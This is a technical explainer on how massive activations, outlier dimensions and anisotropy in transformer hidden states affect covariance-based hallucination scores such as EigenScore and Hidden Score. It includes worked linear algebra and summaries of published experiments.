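# Outlier dimensions and anisotropy in transformer hidden states, and how they distort covariance-based hallucination scores

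## What covariance-based hallucination scores compute

A covariance-based hallucination score estimates, from a language model's internal activity, how likely the model's output is to be false. In this literature, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is untrue or unsupported by the available material. Some detectors look claims up in a database or train a classifier on labelled examples, but training-free scores do neither. A program collects vectors from inside the model, puts their inner products in a matrix, and reduces the matrix's eigenvalues to one number. EigenScore and Hidden Score, both from 2024, are the main published examples. Both are based on the idea that the vectors spread out more when the output is unreliable. But the vectors also contain a few very large values, which can dominate the eigenvalues on their own.

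### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is usually several thousand. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and each of the vector's $d$ positions is called a coordinate, or dimension.

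Each layer adds something to the hidden states it receives. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

$$H_{l+1} = H_l + A_{l+1} + M_{l+1}$$

leaving out some rescaling operations. $H_l$ holds the hidden states of all tokens. $A_{l+1}$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $M_{l+1}$ comes from a small feed-forward network that treats each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a large number that an early layer writes into some coordinate stays there until a later layer writes the opposite.

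### Detection as a ranking task

A detector assigns every answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more suspect. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that correct answers almost always score higher than hallucinated ones.

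AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an artefact that adds the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change it. An artefact does harm when its size varies between answers for reasons unrelated to their truth.

The AUROC also depends on how answers are labelled as correct. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), who introduced EigenScore in *INSIDE*, accept an answer if its word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-L) exceeds 0.5, or alternatively if a separate model rates the two as similar enough. When they raised only the overlap threshold, from 0.3 to 0.7, on one question-answering dataset, EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.835. Sriramanan and colleagues rely mostly on human annotation, and object that an answer can contain several hallucinated words without losing much ROUGE-L. AUROCs from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, and a gain of one or two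 points from adjusting a score is small compared with the effect of the labelling rule.

### Gram matrix, eigenvalues and volume

Two short vectors are enough to show the linear algebra. Let $a = (2, 1, 0)$ and $b = (2, 0, 1)$. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so $a \cdot a = 5$, $b \cdot b = 5$ and $a \cdot b = 4$. The Gram matrix is the table of these inner products:

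$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. $G$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The 9 corresponds to the sum $a + b$, which captures what the two vectors have in common, and the 1 to their difference $a - b$. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant, here 9, which equals the squared area of the parallelogram with sides $a$ and $b$. With more vectors, the area becomes a volume. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, and so the log of the squared volume. The volume is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions, and close to zero when they are nearly identical.

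The matrix of coordinates against coordinates, $aa^\top + bb^\top$, is 3 by 3 in this example and has eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0. Its nonzero eigenvalues always match those of the smaller matrix, so using the smaller one saves a great deal of computation when there are ten vectors with thousands of coordinates each. Up to a scaling factor, the larger matrix is the uncentred second-moment matrix of the vectors. If the average vector is subtracted first, it is a covariance matrix in the ordinary statistical sense. In papers on hallucination detection, "covariance" often refers to any of these matrices.

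Centring means subtracting the average from each vector. The average of $a$ and $b$ is $(2, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so centring leaves $(0, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and its negative, with eigenvalues 1 and 0. The large eigenvalue, which came from the shared part, is gone, and the one that came from the difference is unchanged. But centred vectors sum to zero, so at least one eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is always 0, which makes the determinant 0 and its logarithm minus infinity. The standard fix is to add a small constant $\alpha$, called a ridge term, to every eigenvalue. With $\alpha = 0.001$ the eigenvalues become 1.001 and 0.001, and the log-determinant is about −6.9. Any eigenvalue far below $\alpha$ then contributes roughly $\log \alpha$, however small it was before.

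### Several answers, or the tokens of one text

EigenScore compares whole answers. Chen and colleagues put the same question to a model ten times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ. From each answer they take the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer and treat it as a summary of that answer, its embedding. Layers near the middle worked clearly better than the first or the final ones in their tests, and the last token worked better than an average over tokens. With $K$ answers whose embeddings form the columns of a $d \times K$ matrix $Z$, the score is

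$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K} \log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i, \qquad \Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues after the addition of $\alpha = 0.001$. $J_d$ is a centring matrix, although it centres each vector over its own coordinates and so leaves most of what the answers share in place. The formula does not fix the base of the logarithm. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, a third-party implementation in a library of uncertainty estimators, uses natural logarithms; another base multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone.

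Chen and colleagues justify the logarithm by analogy to differential entropy, the version of Shannon entropy for continuous quantities. For a Gaussian distribution, differential entropy equals half the log-determinant of the covariance plus a constant. The analogy is loose because ten points in a space of several thousand dimensions have a singular covariance matrix, whose log-determinant is minus infinity. EigenScore therefore measures the volume within the few directions that the answers span, and the ridge term supplies the variance in the remaining directions.

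Hidden Score dispenses with the repeated sampling. Sriramanan and colleagues run one text through the model once and collect the hidden states of all its $m$ tokens at a chosen layer as the columns of a matrix $H$. Their score is

$$\text{Hidden Score} = \frac{1}{m} \log\det(H^\top H) = \frac{2}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sigma_i$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $H$, the square roots of the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $H^\top H$. The $m$ tokens include both the prompt and the response, so part of the score depends on text that the model did not write. The formula has no centring and no ridge term. The score is finite only if the hidden states are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. The calculation uses existing text, so the response can come from one model and the hidden states from another. This allows tests on the output of closed models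 such as GPT-4.

Hidden Score's appeal is its speed. It took 2.7 seconds per example for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, while EigenScore, which needs extra answers, took about 98 seconds. Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.793 for EigenScore, without clipping large values, using LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a conversational question-answering dataset. Simple word overlap among the ten answers reached 0.748. On FAVA-Annotation, a collection of longer passages in which human annotators marked the errors, Sriramanan and colleagues found 0.590 for EigenScore and 0.584 for Hidden Score. Neither result is far above chance, and the comparison is not quite fair to EigenScore, because GPT-3 generated the sampled answers while Llama-2-7B supplied the hidden states. Hidden Score did much better on some kinds of error than others, with 0.805 on passages about invented things (120 samples) and 0.563 on subjective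 claims presented as fact (182 samples).

### Why the vectors should spread out

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, state the common assumption that uncertainty shows in how widely the hidden states scatter. They apply it to another set of vectors, the hidden states of one token across all layers. They calculate a log-determinant with a ridge term for each token, then train a small classifier on the resulting sequence. *EigenTrack* (2025) likewise feeds statistics of covariance eigenvalues into a trained recurrent network, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94. Such classifiers can learn from labelled examples to discount a feature that does not track errors. EigenScore and Hidden Score have no such correction, so their scores change with the eigenvalues, whatever the cause.

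With several sampled answers, the assumption is easy to justify because a model with no stable answer produces different ones, so their embeddings differ and the volume grows. The assumption fails when the model repeats the same mistake. In one example from Chen and colleagues, LLaMA-7B names the Detroit Red Wings every time as the team with the most Stanley Cups (the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens). The EigenScore is identical to that of a question the model answers correctly every time.

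The link is weaker for the tokens of a single text, because there is no obvious reason why the hidden states of a false sentence should point in more varied directions than those of a true one. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that models have absorbed enough facts in training for false statements to leave a trace in the hidden states. This is plausible but doesn't determine whether the volume should go up or down. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual interpretation, that hallucinations are associated with larger volumes and so with a more diffuse representation.

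Both scores also change with the form of the prompt. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested them on four newer open models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. By a count of their results on four datasets, the instruction lowered the AUROC in 48 of 96 settings for EigenScore and in 53 of 96 for Hidden Score. It also shifted the distribution of Hidden Scores among answers that were all wrong, so right answers replacing wrong ones cannot explain that shift.

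### Three ways to summarise eigenvalues

Both scores summarize the eigenvalues by their mean logarithm, though other summaries are possible. The mean logarithm depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Ignoring the ridge term, doubling every vector multiplies each eigenvalue by four and raises the mean logarithm by $\log 4$. Equal proportional changes in small and large eigenvalues also have equal effects, so a drop from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the mean as much as a drop from 1,000 to 100.

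Matrix entropy starts by dividing the eigenvalues by their sum, which turns them into proportions $q_i$, and then takes the Shannon entropy of those proportions:

$$\text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy of the normalized eigenvalues is 0 when only one eigenvalue is nonzero and reaches its maximum, $\log m$, when all $m$ are equal. Doubling every vector does not change it. Yeats and colleagues took this measure from research on the information content of hidden states and tested it as a hallucination detector.

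A cruder summary counts the singular values that are at least some fraction $\tau$ of the largest, $\sigma_i \geq \tau \sigma_1$, where $\tau$ might be one tenth. The count is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors have comparable extent. It too ignores the vectors' overall length, and its cutoff depends entirely on $\sigma_1$.

These summaries can disagree completely about the same matrix. Yeats and colleagues fed templated answers to multiplication questions into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and deliberately damaged some of them. When they repeated the response several times with contradictory results, matrix entropy detected the damage with an AUROC of 0.99, while Hidden Score's AUROC was 0.00 even at its best layer. When they cut the response short, the figures were reversed. Length probably explains much of this. Repetition adds tokens, which raises the maximum possible entropy,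 but the added tokens nearly copy earlier ones and contribute small eigenvalues that lower the mean logarithm. Neither effect depends on whether the multiplication is right.

Very large coordinates are another such influence. If we change the 2 shared by the vectors $a$ and $b$ to 100, their difference is still $(0, 1, -1)$.

| Summary | Shared coordinate 2 | Shared coordinate 100 |
|---|---|---|
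| Eigenvalues | 9 and 1 | 20,001 and 1 |
| Mean natural logarithm | 1.10 | 4.95 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.33 | 0.0005 |
| Singular values at least a tenth of the largest | 2 | 1 |

The pair now looks far more spread out by the mean logarithm, but almost like a single direction by the entropy and the count. Hidden states in real transformers contain coordinates this much larger than the rest, in both true and false answers. If the large coordinate contributed the same amount to every answer's score, the AUROC would not change. Its effect on each kind of score therefore depends on how much that contribution varies between answers, and how much of the variation that separates true from false remains visible beside it.

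## Massive activations, outlier dimensions and anisotropy in hidden states

Three irregularities in hidden states are easy to confuse. A massive activation is a single value, at one token and one coordinate, that is about a thousand or more times larger than the median value of its hidden state. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are unusually large or variable across many tokens. Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions, so that even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity (the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths). Any of the three can produce one very large eigenvalue in a Gram matrix, but they don't all distort a hallucination score in the same way, because they involve different tokens and vary by different amounts from one text to the next.

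### Massive activations in LLaMA2 and Mixtral

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activation" for a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median magnitude at its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at one layer, and at most four of them are massive. They occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or newline. A text with no full stop or newline has only the two at the first token.

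Across 100 sequences, the two largest values averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, while the median was near 0.2. Those two values alone give a vector a length of almost 3,000, whereas a vector with 0.2 in each of the model's 4,096 coordinates would have a length of 12.8. Ordinary tokens are somewhat longer than 12.8 because a few of their coordinates are well above the median, but the gap is still very large, and it is wider in a Gram matrix, whose diagonal entries are squared lengths.

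Other models have the same kind of values in different places. The magnitudes below come from one example per model.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; some instances of "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

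In LLaMA2-70B, single values exceed 15,000. The coordinates are fixed for each model, whatever the input.

The tokens with massive activations differ more between model families. GPT-2 and MPT, like LLaMA2-13B, have massive activations only at the first token. Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B also have them at delimiters and at some words with little meaning of their own. LLaMA2-70B has them at certain numerals too, such as those in dates. The number of such tokens in a text can therefore depend on its punctuation and wording, although in a long Mixtral input most of them come early.

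Instruction tuning mostly preserves the pattern of massive activations, although Mixtral's newline tokens lose their massive values. A beginning-of-text marker, which many programs insert automatically, can also change which tokens have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues left this marker out of their main measurements. Adding it didn't change the pattern in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but some of Mixtral's massive activations moved to the marker. Two implementations of the same hallucination score could therefore include slightly different massive tokens in the matrix.

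Massive activations are present in most of the network's layers. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. In LLaMA2-13B, they first appear at layer 4. The middle layers, where EigenScore works best, are well within this range.

### What the massive values do

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the massive values carry important information about the text. They overwrote the values at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They then measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next token, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

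| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive values set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive values set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Setting an equal number of median-sized values to zero made no difference, so the damage comes specifically from zeroing the massive ones. Replacing the massive values with a fixed average made almost no difference, so the model's performance depends on their presence but not on how they vary from one text to another. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input.

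The constants act through attention. From layer 3 onwards in LLaMA2-7B, most attention goes to the two tokens with massive activations. This makes them attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Their contribution to later tokens is nearly identical across positions and texts, so it effectively adds a constant.

The massive values are therefore unlikely to carry much evidence about whether an answer is true. They could still correlate with truth incidentally through punctuation, for example if true answers contained more full stops.

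Massive activations vary only slightly relative to their means. Across sequences, the standard deviation of the largest one was 141.0 in LLaMA2-7B, or 5.5% of its mean, and 14.6 in LLaMA2-13B, or 1.1%. Ordinary positions vary far more relative to their means. Of the six that Sun, Chen and colleagues list, five have a standard deviation larger than the absolute value of the mean, and the sixth has a standard deviation of 0.7 and a mean of 0.9. But the standard deviations of ordinary positions in these models are only 0.3 to 0.8, so massive activations vary far more in absolute terms. Covariance depends on absolute variation, so activations described as "largely constant" in this literature can still have a large variance.

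### How a massive activation forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive values to one or two feed-forward blocks near the start of the network. The paper numbers attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so each layer counts as two blocks. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 writes the large values, and block 62 cancels them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 writes them, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The blocks in between usually contribute a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same coordinates, so the residual stream carries the large values forward almost unchanged.

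Each block first normalizes its input, usually with RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square value and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor. Before this scaling, no normalized coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a 4,096-dimensional model. The network's own blocks process a raw value of 2,500 only after normalization, while a detector that reads the residual stream directly receives the raw value.

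The feed-forward block then computes

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the normalized vector, the three $W$'s are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. SiLU returns large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero. The block multiplies two quantities that both grow with $h$, so its output can grow with the square of its input.

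In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU returns its inputs almost unchanged for the tokens that become massive. Each output coordinate $k$ is then a quadratic form in $h$. For the few coordinates that host massive values, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this form far exceeds the rest, which leaves

$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k \,(s \cdot h)^2$$

with almost the same unit vector $s$ for all of them. A token whose vector lines up with $s$ gets large values in all these coordinates at once, in the fixed proportions that the $\lambda_k$ set. Other tokens get next to nothing. The four massive values in the 2024 example from LLaMA2-7B (2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477) fit this well if each token has one value in each coordinate: both pairs have a ratio of about 1.7.

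The first token lines up with $s$ because it can attend only to itself, which reduces each early attention block to the same fixed linear map in every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that had barely changed during training. Full stops and newlines line up with $s$ for a similar reason. In early layers, several attention heads give most of the weight at such a token to the token itself, which isolates it almost as effectively as being first.

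Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute one assumption in this account. They compared the input and output vectors of SiLU for first tokens in six models. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B, where SiLU also removed most of the input vector's length. They conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B comes close to meeting the assumption.

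They propose a narrower trigger, a single input coordinate that they call the gating channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. In one example its value was 8.8 at the first token, where no other coordinate reached 2, and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four tokens. Let $x$ be the value in such a coordinate. Mao and colleagues prove that, as $x$ grows, the block's output approaches

$$x^2 \sum_{j} \alpha_j \, \omega_j$$

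where $\omega_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled to unit length. The weights $\alpha_j$ depend only on the trained matrices, and they are zero wherever SiLU blocks the signal. For coordinate 894, one column receives 99.98% of the squared weight, and that column already has the shape of a massive activation, with a few enormous entries and thousands of tiny ones.

To test this, Mao and colleagues filled the input with random numbers and moved the largest into coordinate 894. Massive values appeared in the output, but not when the largest number went into coordinate 0 or 1742 instead. The other five models also have a gating coordinate, though in three of them (Qwen2.5-1.5B, QwQ-32B and Ministral-3-3B) the trigger is a very negative value rather than a very positive one.

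Another of their experiments suggests that the gating coordinate does not act alone. They overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token with a range of values and measured how much attention the token received one layer later. Its share stayed near 0.89 for every value above about −2.5 and fell to 0.46 only below −7.5. Ordinary tokens have values around 0 or 1 in this coordinate without developing massive activations, so if the coordinate alone determined which tokens develop them, setting it to 1 at the first token should have removed the effect. The rest of that token's vector presumably contributes, which brings the account closer to the one Sun, Canziani and colleagues give, in which the vector aligns with a whole direction and a single coordinate is a special case.

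In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute a larger role to normalization. In Qwen3-4B, RMSNorm treats the first token much like the others until layer 7. There, the first token's values happen to lie in coordinates with large scaling factors, so normalization makes its vector much longer than those of the other tokens. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. Their tests indicate that the feed-forward block is the main cause of the massive activation, while RMSNorm regulates its size.

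Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B inputs from different tasks and found that the first token's vector had nearly the same length and direction throughout the middle layers, whatever the input. Similarly, in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of massive tokens point in varied directions before the block that writes the large values but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Two massive tokens in one text therefore add roughly one direction to a Gram matrix.

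### Which architectures avoid massive activations

Transformers can be trained without developing massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied one design choice at a time in a series of 7-billion-parameter models, most of them trained on 100 billion tokens, and recorded the largest activation in each.

| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama-style model | 3,818 | 10.1 |
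| No weight decay in training | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice the training data | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Feed-forward blocks replaced by single linear layers | 688 | 12.5 |
| Extra normalization at each block's output | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 10.0 |

Attention computes its weights from vectors called queries and keys. Models with the two designs that bring the maximum closest to 100 predict text as well as the standard model. Normalization affects the maximum far more than the type of feed-forward block does. When an older ungated block replaced the gated one in the formula above, the maximum was still 3,369.

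Changes to attention can also remove the large values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that a gate on the attention output, computed from the current hidden state, practically eliminates them with little increase in perplexity. Gates that depend only on position or on the token's initial embedding leave strong attention sinks in place. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier trained a small GPT-2 model with one additional learned key and value vector per attention head, which can serve as the constant that the network otherwise has to produce. Its massive activations disappeared and its predictions were equally good. Neither a learned sink token at the start of the text nor an additional key and value fixed at zero had this effect.

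OpenAI's GPT-OSS models let each attention head learn to assign part of its weight to no token, which ought to reduce the need for a sink. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), these models still have massive activations at the beginning-of-text marker. Gemma 7B's token vectors start out very long. The network shortens all of them except the first, which creates a similar imbalance, then lengthens them again in late layers. A search for unusually large absolute values could miss this imbalance, but a Gram matrix would show it.

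Many recent models are hybrids that use linear attention or a similar recurrent mechanism in most layers and full attention only every few layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined 12 released checkpoints from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. Large values occur in all of them and peak just before each full-attention layer. Qwen3.5 shows this pattern even though it has gates on its full-attention output. In smaller models that Su and colleagues trained, such gates made the peaks much lower but did not remove them. Su and colleagues followed the largest coordinate of a chosen token through the layers instead of applying a fixed threshold, so some of their peaks may be too small to count as massive under the 2024 definition.

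The layers between the peaks retain more of the peak value when full attention is more frequent. In five families of 1.3-billion-parameter research models with full attention in every twelfth layer, the layers in between retained on average 7% to 27% of the peak value. With full attention in every third layer, they retained 78% to 93%. The choice of layer for hallucination detection can therefore matter more in a hybrid than in an older model, because a "middle layer" may fall on a peak in one model and in a trough in another.

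The large values are as necessary in hybrids as in LLaMA2. Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero at every full-attention input in six research models, and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Zeroing four random coordinates instead had little effect in the two models where they tried it.

The designs that avoid massive activations are mostly experimental. None of the released model families in these papers is clearly free of them, so a detector for current models has to allow for them.

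### Outlier dimensions

In 2022, while developing 8-bit arithmetic for language models, Dettmers and colleagues described outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues apply their definition by counting a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. By this test, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25. None of them has massive activations.

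This result follows partly from the definitions. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a coordinate that is enormous at two tokens and ordinary elsewhere exceeds 6.0 at only 0.05% of tokens, far below the 6% threshold. The result also shows that coordinates 1415 and 2533 are not fairly large at the remaining tokens. In a twenty-token answer, however, two tokens with massive activations make up 10% of the text, so the 6% rule would no longer separate massive activations from outlier dimensions. Many question-answering datasets have answers about that short, so a rule for finding outlier dimensions there should use a long reference text instead of the answer.

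A network can have an outlier dimension without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in the vision transformer MAE ViT-L, but its coordinate 927 is uniformly large across tokens.

Massive activations and outlier dimensions also differ in scale. The sum of a Gram matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared values in the vectors. A coordinate with the value 10 at each of 100 tokens adds 10,000 to that sum, while one massive activation of 2,557 adds 6.5 million. In a text that contains a token with a massive activation, outlier dimensions therefore affect the largest eigenvalue less than the massive activation does. They matter more when the matrix leaves out such tokens, as it may when a score uses only the last token of each answer.

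Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use the term "rogue dimensions" for coordinates with an average far from zero and disproportionately high variance. They identify these coordinates by their effect on cosine similarity, whereas Dettmers and colleagues use a magnitude threshold, so the two methods can pick different coordinates in the same model. In the last layer of XLNet, coordinate 667 has an average value of 180.0. The other coordinates average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

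Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers of four models and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The results were quite different from those of the experiments on massive activations. The coordinates that most influenced cosine similarity were not the ones that most influenced the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so a similarity score that depends on them is likely to respond to text length and format.

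### Anisotropy and the dispute about its cause

Ethayarajh defined anisotropy in 2019 as the expected cosine similarity of two randomly sampled words. With $n$ random pairs of hidden states $u$ and $v$ from one layer, the estimate is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,v)} \cos(u, v), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If hidden states pointed equally in all directions, their average cosine similarity would be near 0. Ethayarajh found high values in language models, and in the last layer of GPT-2 the vectors for almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Researchers usually describe the hidden states as occupying a narrow cone.

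Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the average similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for four transformers, each with 768 dimensions and 12 layers, using 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia text. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the shortened vectors still explained. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each transformer.

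| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variance explained without top one | Variance explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 99.8% | 99% |
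| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 99% | 95% |

The last two columns are more relevant to a detector than the first three. In GPT-2, the top coordinate supplies three quarters of the average similarity, but the remaining coordinates still explain 82% of the differences between pairs, so the top coordinate mostly adds a constant. BERT's top coordinate supplies a similar share of the average, but the remaining coordinates explain only 5% of the differences, so ranking pairs by similarity in that layer is nearly the same as ranking them by one coordinate. As with the AUROC of a hallucination score, only the part that varies between pairs affects the ranking, and the degree of anisotropy is a poor guide to the size of that part.

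Massive activations can't explain the GPT-2 figure. GPT-2 has them only at the first token, and the input sequences were 128 tokens long, so only about one in 64 random token pairs includes a first token.

Researchers still disagree about whether the cone is a basic feature of transformers or is caused by a few coordinates. If it is a basic feature, most coordinates should contribute to it, and removing a handful should leave it largely intact. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that the cone lies along one axis or in a very small subspace, and that the anisotropy is an artefact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to outliers.

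The split by coordinate doesn't quite establish this, because it divides every term by the full length of the vectors, and the rogue dimensions make up most of that length. If two vectors are both $(100, 1, 1)$, the first coordinate contributes 99.98% of their cosine similarity, yet the similarity is still 1 after that coordinate is removed. Vectors can therefore be strongly crowded together in the other coordinates even when those coordinates contribute little. A better test is to delete the rogue dimensions and recalculate the similarities. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses this way and report that the results are extremely sensitive to the deletion. They also found that standardization, which gives every coordinate the same mean and variance, brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. Their case against a uniform cone is fairly strong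 for these four models, mainly because of the recalculation.

It is much weaker evidence about transformers in general. The four models date from 2018 and 2019, have under a fifth as many dimensions as LLaMA2-7B, and include two (BERT and RoBERTa) that predict masked words instead of the next word. Results from newer models provide only indirect evidence. The training experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that normalization can change the largest activation by a factor of 40 while perplexity stays near 10, so at least the extreme values depend on design choices. But those experiments did not measure the similarity of random token pairs. The cosine similarities near 1 in Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-4B are for massive tokens, and each text has only a handful of these. For ordinary tokens in a current model, measuring anisotropy directly is safer than using a figure from GPT-2.

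### The mean inside the second-moment matrix

Anisotropy has an exact counterpart in the matrices behind hallucination scores. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be hidden states with mean $\mu$, and write each one as $\mu + (x_i - \mu)$. If we multiply out $x_i x_i^\top$ and average over $i$, the cross terms vanish because the deviations sum to zero. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i x_i^\top = C + \mu\mu^\top$$

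The left side is the uncentred second-moment matrix, and $C$ is the covariance matrix. The term $\mu\mu^\top$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, with the mean $\mu$ as its eigenvector.

For example, the second-moment matrix of the vectors $a = (2,1,0)$ and $b = (2,0,1)$ has nonzero eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5. The first is the squared length of their mean, $\mu = (2, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the second is the nonzero eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. The eigenvalues separate this way only because $a - b$ is orthogonal to the mean. In general, the mean and covariance can both contribute to the same eigenvalue, but the largest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix is always at least $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.

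If every vector has length 1, then $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, and the eigenvalues sum to 1. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total is then at least the anisotropy. For GPT-2, the anisotropy is 0.885, so one direction accounts for at least 88% of the total even without any contribution from the covariance. When the vectors differ in length, a single long one is enough to produce a dominant eigenvalue, because the largest eigenvalue of a Gram matrix is at least the squared length of its longest vector.

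The identity also shows how an outlier dimension differs from a massive activation. Suppose an outlier dimension has the constant value 10 at all 100 tokens of a text. Its second moment is 100, all of it from the mean. If a massive activation makes another coordinate 2,557 at the first token, and that coordinate is close to zero at the other 99, its second moment is about 65,380, with 650 from the mean and 64,730 from the covariance. Centring over the tokens would remove the outlier dimension's contribution but leave 99% of the second moment produced by the massive activation.

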